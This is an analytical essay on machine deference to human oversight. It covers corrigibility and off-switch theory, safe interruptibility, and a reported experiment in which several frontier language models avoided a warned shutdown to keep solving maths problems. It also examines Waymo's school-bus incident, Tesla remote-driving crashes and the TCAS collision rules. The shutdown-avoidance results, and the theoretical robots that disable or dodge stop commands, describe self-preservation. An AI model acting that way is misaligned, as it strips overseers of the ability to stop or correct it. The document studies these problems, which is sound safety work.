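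Hard-coding the stop command isn't always enough either. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty robot avoids situations where the command works. A delivery robot could do the same by choosing streets with no radio coverage. Carey tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward made even the working robot shut down and achieve nothing. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by stopping worked when avoiding the command carried a slight penalty, but failed when avoiding it brought a slight gain.

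Carey's preferred design is a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else. Engineers could check its code rigorously, and it would work even if the designers had made large mistakes in the rest of the system. The main software should also have no incentive to remove or damage it.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the shared goal and the rational human. Like an onboard model, the robot in this game has readings that the human can't see.

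Their main example is a software assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth zero:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
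| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the machine shares the user's goal and the user never reasons badly, the machine can do better by not always deferring.

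Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side has all the relevant information that the other side has, it can make the decision alone, even if neither side knows everything. A driverless car and its remote assistant usually don't meet this condition, because the car has current sensor readings and the assistant may know about a road closure. But if the assistant can send the car everything they know, the car never needs to defer. This is a good argument for sending reasons instead of verdicts. If the assistant tells the car that the object is a bag, the car can combine that with its own knowledge, but if the assistant only says "proceed", the car has to guess why.

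Partial improvements in information can make a machine defer less often. In a variant of the file example, giving the user more detail about the operating system raised the average value from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the assistant then asked about only one type of code instead of both. Increasing the number of messages the machine can send may also reduce how often it defers. A drop in how often a fleet asks for help therefore doesn't by itself show whether the fleet has become safer or less safe. Garber and colleagues don't know how common such cases are in practice.

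Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case closer to remote supervision. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grasp from a top shelf. Its depth cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator on the floor can't see this. The grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is broken. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent, so the grasp looks worthwhile:

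0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The operator would therefore approve it. The robot expects that approval and would lose 100 points by asking, so it goes ahead without asking, and the stack is likely to fall.

The failure happens because the operator treats a request as routine. If the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this, the request is itself a reason to stop the grasp. The robot and operator then lose 100 points instead of 840. If the robot asked about every grasp, its requests would be useless as warnings.

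Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, so the outcome depends heavily on how the operator reacts. An onboard veto would be simpler, because the robot could decline the grasp as soon as its sensors detected the broken bracket. The case supports giving the onboard model a veto over movements when it has direct evidence of a hazard.

### Learning without resisting interruption

A robot that obeys stop commands may learn to avoid them. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot able to disable its stop button would have a similar incentive to do so.

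Orseau and Armstrong call a learning robot safely interruptible if interruptions don't bias what it eventually learns. In the long run, it has to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a robot meets this condition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, update the estimated value of an action towards these targets:

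Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Sarsa's target uses the action actually taken, including a forced stop, so going outside looks worse. Q-learning's target uses the best available action, whether or not somebody stopped the robot from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions, and that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible too if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can be fixed as easily. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several robots learning at once.

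The proof requires that a stop command sometimes have no effect during learning so that the robot explores enough, though the probability that the command works rises towards 1. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but not when the robot is near people.

Safe interruptibility also conflicts with the off-switch game, in which a stop is evidence that the action was bad. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right rewards, so the robot has nothing to learn from a stop. If the person actually brought the robot in because rain was ruining the boxes, a safely interruptible robot would keep going out in the rain until its designers corrected the rewards.

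### The case for obeying every stop order

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the possibility that a machine's goals are wrong. The paper calls a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's control over any new systems it creates.

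"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that uncertainty about goals is not enough to make a machine accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it they are unhappy. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself.

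The last row of the earlier table gives a way to put numbers on the disagreement. The robot is 99 percent sure that the object is a bag, the operator orders it to stop, and driving on seems to be worth 6.7 points. Now suppose that in some situations where the robot calculates 99 percent, the true figure is 80 percent. Counting situations without a stop order as zero, a policy of ignoring stop orders gains 0.72 points per situation when the robot's figure is right and loses 4.6 when it is wrong. The break-even point is:

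0.72 / (0.72 + 4.6) ≈ 0.14

If the robot is overconfident in this way in more than about 14 percent of situations, it does better by always obeying stop orders. If the penalty for a collision is 300 points instead of 30, because the object might be a person, obeying is better even when the 99 percent figure is right.

The same argument doesn't support obeying every order to proceed, because the delivery robot loses 10 points by wrongly obeying "stop" but 30 by wrongly obeying "proceed". An operator's "proceed" can still be useful evidence, but the robot should be able to reject it based on its onboard model.

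Soares and colleagues found it hard to build obedience into a machine's goals. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the machine has a reason to prevent people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the machine has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving dangerously. They also tried adjusting the reward so that the machine expects the same value either way, but this creates other problems:

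- A machine that writes control software for heavy machinery would accept no inconvenience at all, however small, to make that machinery obey stop commands.
- Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails is worth 10 by the machine's reckoning, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

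Most robots can avoid these problems because stopping doesn't have to be one of their goals. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty begins when the machine can reason about how to interfere with the button. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. These mechanisms are similar to Carey's separate module.

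This matters more when a large model controls the robot. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued with the problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down.

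Thorstad argues that this is weak evidence about catastrophic situations, since the task involved no significant harm and clearer instructions largely solved the problem. These models are also no longer the most capable. But the results are a good reason not to make a robot's stop command rely on a model following instructions, because compliance depended on the wording and on the model.

### When stopping does harm

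The off-switch game gives switching off a value of zero, but a moving machine may not have a harmless way to stop. Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a tramline, and stopping there would cost 50 points. Driving on is now better than stopping whether the object ahead is a bag or a box. A perfect operator would always let the robot continue, so deferring is worth 2 points, the same as acting. With an operator who errs at rate e, it is worth:

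2 × (1 − e) − 50 × e = 2 − 52e

Deferring can now only make things worse. A taxi that stops in a live traffic lane can pose a similar problem.

Soares and colleagues saw this difficulty too. If a machine is constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives, stopping all its heavy equipment at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the machine running for days. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites later work by Carey and Everitt that explicitly requires shutdown not to cause harm. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the right behaviour may differ between them.

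These objections mainly concern how a machine stops, and meeting them doesn't require giving it the power to refuse. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption hands control to a separate policy chosen in advance, which might halt the robot at once or first move it away from a cliff. The Singapore document likewise recommends a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing an agent to shutting it down. The delivery robot could obey every stop order by clearing the tramline before halting.

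But software that can choose where to stop might keep rejecting places as unsafe and never stop. Designers could prevent this by limiting the manoeuvre to, say, five metres and ten seconds, so that a wrong estimate by the onboard model could delay the stop but not cancel it.

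## Refusing remote advice in practice

The arguments so far support a machine that obeys every order to stop but can reject permission to proceed. Waymo says its cars can reject any unsafe remote advice. But in January 2026, one sent a remote agent a question about a stopped school bus, got the wrong answer and acted on it.

### A stopped bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus was picking up children in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop signs were extended from the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates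 transport accidents.

While the Waymo was stopped, three vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle then passed in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo did the same, and there was no crash.

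As of 7 September 2026, NTSB had not published a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). It had published a preliminary account, but no final report or recommendations. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028. NTSB is also investigating other cases, including one on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on 25 March.

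Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces earlier cases of its cars passing school buses to a different cause, a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. After stopping for a bus, a car could wrongly calculate that the car itself was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

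The onboard software was wrong about school buses in the autumn, and a remote agent was wrong about one in January. The update made waiting for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of the way, but that doesn't help if the agent has just told the car that it has no reason to wait.

The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, is now examining whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. It isn't clear how many of the incidents involved a remote agent. NTSB's preliminary account describes an agent's answer only for 12 January.

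### What the companies had promised

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances. The office's finding that every company claimed its software would ignore dangerous remote advice is too broad, because Tesla's letter contains no such claim. Nuro, by contrast, wrote that it designed its software to "override remote assistant inputs that could create a risk to safety".

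The Austin case doesn't strictly contradict Waymo's promise that its software rejects unsafe paths. The remote agent answered a factual question and, as far as the NTSB account shows, didn't suggest a path. The software itself determined that the vehicle could go.

A collision check might not have stopped the car either, because passing the bus can be dangerous even when the lane is clear. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus. Waymo points out in its recall report that the cars' systems for detecting people kept working as the cars passed stopped buses. Those systems are much more useful for a child already in view than for one hidden by the bus.

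A stop arm is a logical constraint rather than a physical one, since nothing solid blocks the lane. Tener and Lanir's proposal lets operators override logical constraints, so the agent's wrong answer would have prevailed. That is a serious problem for the proposal, because some traffic rules protect people the car can't see yet.

Zoox makes the strongest promise, that its cars will ignore guidance that conflicts with reality. Zoox can keep it only if the car interprets its surroundings correctly, and a car often requests guidance because it can't.

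Neither the lack of a US driving licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the Austin agent's advice, though Markey's office asked about both. The agent was in Michigan, and the office itself found that Waymo's agents without US licences are overseas. Waymo's usual delay from its American centres is also far shorter than the time several vehicles took to drive past the bus. A frozen video feed could have shown outdated information for longer, and the NTSB hasn't ruled one out. The office's remaining question, why the car followed the advice, is harder to answer.

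### Why the answer was hard to reject

Waymo hasn't published the car's own estimate, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the onboard model gives a 70 percent chance that the signals are active, and the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time whether they are active or not. The car can receive a "No" in two ways:

Signals active, agent wrong: 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035

Signals off, agent right: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

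The chance that the signals are active after a "No" is then:

0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285) ≈ 0.11

A single "No" has cut the estimated probability that the signals are active from 70 percent to 11. If the software simply acts on whatever is more likely, the car drives on. The onboard model's estimate would have needed to start above 95 percent for active signals to remain more likely after that answer, and at that level the model would have had little reason to ask. The main weakness of a right to refuse is that the machine asks when its own evidence is weak, so it has little evidence to weigh against the answer.

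But 11 percent is a large risk when children are boarding a bus. Passing is better than waiting only if:

0.11 × (cost of a wrong pass) < 0.89 × (cost of a needless wait)

Passing is therefore justified only if a wrong pass is less than about 8 times as bad as a needless wait. If the needless wait would last 30 seconds, illegally driving past a school bus would have to be no worse than losing about four minutes, which few people would accept. With these numbers, the car should have waited, even though the agent was probably right.

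The result depends on the onboard model's initial confidence. The break-even column in the table shows how bad a wrong pass can be, measured in needless waits, before passing after one "No" stops being worthwhile. The last column applies when a second agent independently gives the same answer.

| Chance of active signals before asking | After one "No" | Break-even after one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
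|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 19 waits | 0.3% |
| 70% | 11% | 8 waits | 0.6% |
| 90% | 32% | 2 waits | 2% |
| 95% | 50% | 1 wait | 5% |
| 99% | 84% | 0.2 waits | 22% |

A car could refuse remote advice more often without better sensors. It could require near-certainty before passing a school bus, whatever the remote agent answers, though it would sometimes wait unnecessarily. But school buses also park, so the car could sit for hours opposite an empty bus with its lights off.

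A bus that is picking up children usually leaves within a minute or two, so the longer it stands still, the less likely it is to be loading. The delay also becomes a bigger problem. The car could therefore refuse to pass at first and then accept a "No" a few minutes later, ideally after the agent has looked at the bus again.

The agents' error rate may be higher than 5 percent. The questions that Waymo's software can't resolve by itself are probably difficult, so the agents' error rate on them could be well above their average. If it is 20 percent, there is still a 37 percent chance that the signals are active after one "No", and passing is worthwhile only if a wrong pass is less than 1.7 times as bad as a needless wait. Waymo also measures its agents on handling time, not just correctness, which could encourage them to answer quickly.

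The wording of the question is also a problem. A "No" to "is this a school bus with active signals?" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals. The software can check some of these claims against its own evidence. If it has classified the vehicle as a school bus with 99 percent confidence and the agent says it isn't one, the software has good grounds to reject the answer. But it can't do this when it doesn't know which of the three the agent meant. Waymo could split the question into parts and let the agent answer "can't tell". NTSB's account doesn't list the options the agent had on screen.

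### A second opinion

Asking a second agent looks like an easy improvement. If both agents answer "No" and their errors are independent, the chance that the signals are active is:

0.7 × 0.05² / (0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.006

This is about 0.6 percent, so passing is now the better choice unless a wrong pass is worse than about 155 needless waits, which is 77 minutes at 30 seconds a wait. That is a much better basis for driving on, though arguably still not good enough where a child could die.

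Two agents who look at the same video are not independent, however. Both will miss the stop arms if the picture froze before the arms came out or if a van hides the side of the bus, and both will miss a strobing light that is dark in the frame they see. Waymo has been running tests with Austin's school district to learn more about stop-arm lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet, but the public evidence doesn't show whether lighting contributed to the agent's mistake.

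Suppose that four in every five errors come from the picture and mislead both agents in the same way, while the rest are individual slips. The chance that both wrongly answer "No" is then about 4 percent instead of 0.25 percent:

0.7 × 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.94) ≈ 0.09

The second agent reduces the risk only from 11 percent to 9 percent. If both agents receive the same feed, the company may be paying for a second agent that adds almost no new evidence.

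The four vehicles that passed the bus before the agent answered are weak evidence at best that the signals were off. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district has recorded thousands of stop-arm violations this school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Drivers also copy one another, so four vehicles in a row are not four separate judgements. NTSB's account doesn't show whether the onboard software or the agent factored in the passing vehicles.

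A better second opinion would come from something other than the car's cameras. Koopman mentions online apps that track school buses, which Waymo could use to keep its cars away from them. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that sends a warning from a stopped bus to approaching vehicles. Such a warning would give the onboard software a strong reason to reject a "No". The absence of a warning would mean much less, at least until most buses had the equipment.

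Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and it asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when pupils use the buses. Koopman writes that Waymo refused an earlier request of this kind. A pause would have been simpler and would have avoided the disagreement, because cars kept off the road at those times would not have needed remote advice about buses.

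### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

The Austin agent could only answer a question, but Tesla's remote operators can steer the car. Tesla has reported to NHTSA three crashes that happened while they were steering. The table's details come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

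| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph | Not stated |
| January 2026, Austin | Temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | Not stated |
| May 2026, Houston | Hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | None |

All three cars had got stuck or needed help finding their way. In July the onboard software wouldn't move the car forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. The remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and hit the fence. In January a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into the barricade. Engadget reports that in both cases the monitor was behind the wheel and there were no passengers. The Houston car was at the end of a dead-end street when the operator tried to get it out.

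It isn't known whether an onboard veto was active in any of the three crashes. Neither outlet mentions one in its account of the crash reports, and Tesla's letter to Markey doesn't settle the question. All three speeds were below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving, so that limit may well have been working.

A veto on hitting solid objects would have had time to act. At 9 mph a car covers 4 metres a second, and if it brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 1.6 metres. If a remote operator needs a second to react, the car travels 4 metres before they touch the brake, plus whatever distance the network delay adds. The two Austin crashes therefore have three main possible explanations: there was no such veto, the operator could override it, or the sensors missed the object. The stump is a different case, because a veto can't respond to something the sensors don't detect.

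These crashes make a stronger case for an onboard veto than the school bus does. Detecting a fence two metres ahead is mostly a matter of measurement, and the car's own sensors have the advantage of being at the scene. Deciding whether a bus's signals are active takes interpretation, which a person may do better than the software. The veto also restricts the operator less, who can still try to free the car by reversing or turning it away from the fence.

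The software in July had already kept the car stationary, and a veto run by the same software might have kept it stuck. This is a reason to keep the veto narrow. It could block contact with solid objects in the direction of travel and leave the choice of route to the operator. Tall grass or a hanging branch could still trigger it by mistake, and somebody might then have to fetch the car. At these speeds, the veto is probably still worth having.

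### The missing figures

Electrek notes that all three remote interventions in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because interventions that go well don't produce crash reports. Electrek also points out that there is no way to calculate a crash rate, since Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars. May Mobility argued that the companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its software performs. These objections have some merit, since a cautious car may ask for help more often than a reckless one. But without the number of requests, outsiders can't work out how often the remote workers' answers are wrong.

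Waymo's staffing figures aren't enough to work out how often its agents answer the cars. The 70 or so agents on duty cover more than 4 million miles of driving a week, which comes to at most 10.6 seconds of agent time per mile. If an answer takes ten seconds, the agents could be giving about one per mile, or they could be waiting for most of their shifts and giving one every thousand miles.

According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6 percent. Motional credits improvements in its software, which is plausible. But this is a share of sessions, so it doesn't show whether the cars now need help less often overall.

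Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the Austin case, treated the information as confidential, as did May Mobility. Tesla didn't answer the question in its letter of 26 March 2026, although by then its remote operators had driven into both the fence and the barricade. Those crashes became public in May, when Tesla stopped redacting the narratives in its crash reports. The letters are therefore a poor guide to the number of failures.

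A month before the January case, NHTSA asked Waymo for better evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing incidents by encounters would give the rate of illegal passes. NHTSA also asked what criteria the software and the remote agents use to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, and it requested video of any remote assistance during an incident.

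It wouldn't show how often the software rejects bad advice, because NHTSA asked about remote assistance only in cases where something had gone wrong. When a car correctly ignores a wrong "No", it stays behind the stop arm and nobody outside the company hears about it. To test the companies' promise, a regulator would need logs of all the answers, including those the software rejected, and a way to establish which were right. Cameras on the buses could help establish that. Koopman notes that many of the known cases come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see the car.

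## Conflicts that must be settled in seconds: aircraft collision avoidance

The Waymo car in Austin could wait beside the school bus while a remote agent looked at the pictures, but two airliners on a collision course at the same altitude have less than a minute to avoid each other. Since 2003, a fixed aviation rule has required pilots to follow the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system, even if a controller on the ground has ordered the opposite.

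The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), called ACAS in international documents, displays and announces an instruction, which the pilots carry out. Because the pilots act on the instruction, TCAS is only analogous to a robot's onboard model. The air traffic controller corresponds to the remote controller. The comparison is useful because controllers and TCAS have given crews opposite instructions in real emergencies, and investigators have reconstructed the results second by second.

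### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers a signal with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS sends these signals to other aircraft nearby. The delay before each answer gives the distance, and a series of answers shows how quickly the distance is shrinking. From these, TCAS estimates the time left until the aircraft are closest:

τ = distance / closing speed

The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. When τ falls below 48 seconds, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" and starts looking for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb or descend. Two aircraft in level flight trigger an RA only if they are also within 700 feet of each other vertically, according to Ladkin's *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical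 System* (2004).

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots should start to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS keeps monitoring the conflict and can later call for 2,500 feet per minute or reverse both instructions. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so another aircraft may be nearby even when there is no alert.

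### Japan in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002

On 31 January 2001, a controller in Tokyo tried to separate two Japan Airlines aircraft but mixed up their flight numbers. He ordered a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, when he meant to give the order to a DC-10 in level flight. Just after the 747 started down, its TCAS issued a climb instruction, but the crew followed the controller's order and kept descending. The DC-10 was descending too, because its crew was following TCAS. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 just before their paths crossed. The dive seriously injured nine of the 427 people on board.

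Seventeen months later, the same conflict killed 71 people. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen.

A single controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and a late arrival on another screen while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

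The times below, in UTC, come from the FAA's case study and from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start descending |
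| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:13 | Controller tells the Tupolev about traffic at "2 o'clock"; the Boeing is at 10 o'clock |
| 21:35:19 | Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent; the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

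The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot, who had no assigned task on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The instructor pilot replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. Then the controller repeated the order, which ended the discussion. The BFU thinks the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. His first order to descend had ended in the same second that the RA began, and the pilot flying was already pushing the control column forward.

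### The rule before and after

Before the collision, pilots could find rules that supported following either the RA or the controller. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, let pilots use "their best judgement and full authority". Training guidance from 1997, which ICAO (2002) sent to its member states again after the collision, said that a pilot with conflicting instructions "should follow the RA". The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an RA.

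The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. A pilot could take that to mean the controller's orders come first, or that TCAS takes over once the controller has failed. The FAA reports that each crew followed its airline's training.

Under ICAO's revised procedure, which took effect on 27 November 2003, pilots must follow an RA immediately, "unless doing so would jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". They must "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA". ICAO gives stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS.

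The same duties are now part of British law, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Ladkin records that the British regulator had earlier deliberately chosen "should" over "shall" to allow for the rare case in which obeying TCAS makes matters worse.

Controllers have a matching duty, which already existed in 2002. Once a crew reports an RA, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. This duty depends on the crew's report, and the Boeing's crew reported 23 seconds after their RA because the captain was alone at the controls when it came and the radio frequency was busy. By then the controller had turned to the other screen. The controller therefore repeated the order to descend without knowing that seven seconds earlier TCAS had instructed the Tupolev to climb. The BFU recommended sending RAs to controllers automatically.

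### Why the priority is fixed

Pilots have no time to consult the controller after a resolution advisory (RA). At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds between the RA and the collision, and the controller's first order alone took almost eight seconds to say. To ask a question, a crew would have needed a free frequency and a controller at the right screen. The answer would have taken another few seconds, and the aircraft would still have needed time to move.

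TCAS also had newer information. The Zurich radar picture of the two aircraft refreshed at 21:35:12 and again at 21:35:24. In between, the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, though it had already descended to about 35,600. The Boeing's descent first appeared on the screen eight seconds before the collision. A safety notice quoted by FlightGlobal gives the same reason for trusting TCAS first, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

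The remaining reason is coordination. Suppose the two aircraft start at the same height, and that either one, if it climbs or descends, does so at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds:

| Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs (TCAS) | Descends (TCAS) | 1,500 feet |
| Climbs (TCAS) | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends (controller) | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends (controller) | Descends (TCAS) | 0 feet |

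The controller's order was late but not dangerous in itself. Ladkin points out that without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed underneath. Ladkin puts the gap at about 600 feet, although the height of the collision suggests it was closer to 1,100. TCAS was therefore one of the causes of the collision even though both units worked as designed, so a priority rule can be worse than no rule if only one crew follows it.

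So a crew deciding whether to obey an RA has to consider what the other crew will do, as well as whether TCAS or the controller is more accurate. If the Tupolev climbs, it is in danger only if the Boeing climbs too, against its own RA, whereas if it descends, it is in danger if the Boeing obeys its RA and descends. Climbing is therefore safer as long as the Boeing's crew is more likely to obey its RA than to do the opposite.

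A rule that everyone waits for the controller would also coordinate the two aircraft, if the controller were watching both, so coordination alone doesn't justify giving TCAS priority. The case for TCAS also rests on the short time available, its fresher data, and the fact that it issues a resolution advisory only after normal separation has broken down. By then, the crew has evidence that the controller has made a mistake or lost track of the situation. A robot usually has no such warning when it receives a remote instruction.

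The rule still depends on people following it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, studied radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found that crews often don't fly RAs correctly. Some aircraft also operate there every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions.

### Three aircraft, and what the pilots know

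After the BFU recommended making RAs mandatory, Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, argued in a letter to *Flight International* that this was a mistake. He said that any mandatory manoeuvre must be known to work, and that TCAS had been proven correct only for two aircraft. TCAS resolves conflicts pair by pair, and other researchers had found arrangements of several aircraft that no pairwise method can resolve.

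Ladkin's paper gives an example with three aircraft. A and B are flying towards each other while C descends towards them from above. TCAS instructs B to climb and A to descend. B is now climbing towards C, so TCAS instructs B to climb faster and C to keep descending. A and C are then both descending close together, and Ladkin couldn't establish whether TCAS would keep them apart.

Pilots may also have information that TCAS lacks. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights on the left when the controller reported traffic on the right. Ladkin argues that the crew could reasonably have inferred that there was a third aircraft, at their own height or above, which neither they nor TCAS could detect. Descending towards the Boeing might then have seemed safer than climbing towards an aircraft they couldn't see.

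This is a good argument about what a rational crew could do, though Ladkin notes that it isn't a claim about what this crew actually thought. The controller mentioned "2 o'clock" about 16 seconds after the Tupolev had started down, so the phantom aircraft can't have been the reason for descending, but it might have been a reason not to change course afterwards.

In the report that Ladkin criticised, the BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". At night, the crews could see lights but couldn't judge height or direction from them. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, takes the same view in *Follow the TCAS RA* (2021), which recommends training pilots to follow an RA even when they believe they can see the other aircraft.

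That seems right when both aircraft have TCAS and nobody else is nearby. It is weaker when the controller knows about an aircraft that TCAS can't detect, because the crew then has a better basis for deciding. It also doesn't address the three-aircraft problem. The best defence of the rule is probably that three aircraft rarely converge within the same half minute, whereas crews who choose for themselves can collide in an ordinary encounter between two aircraft.

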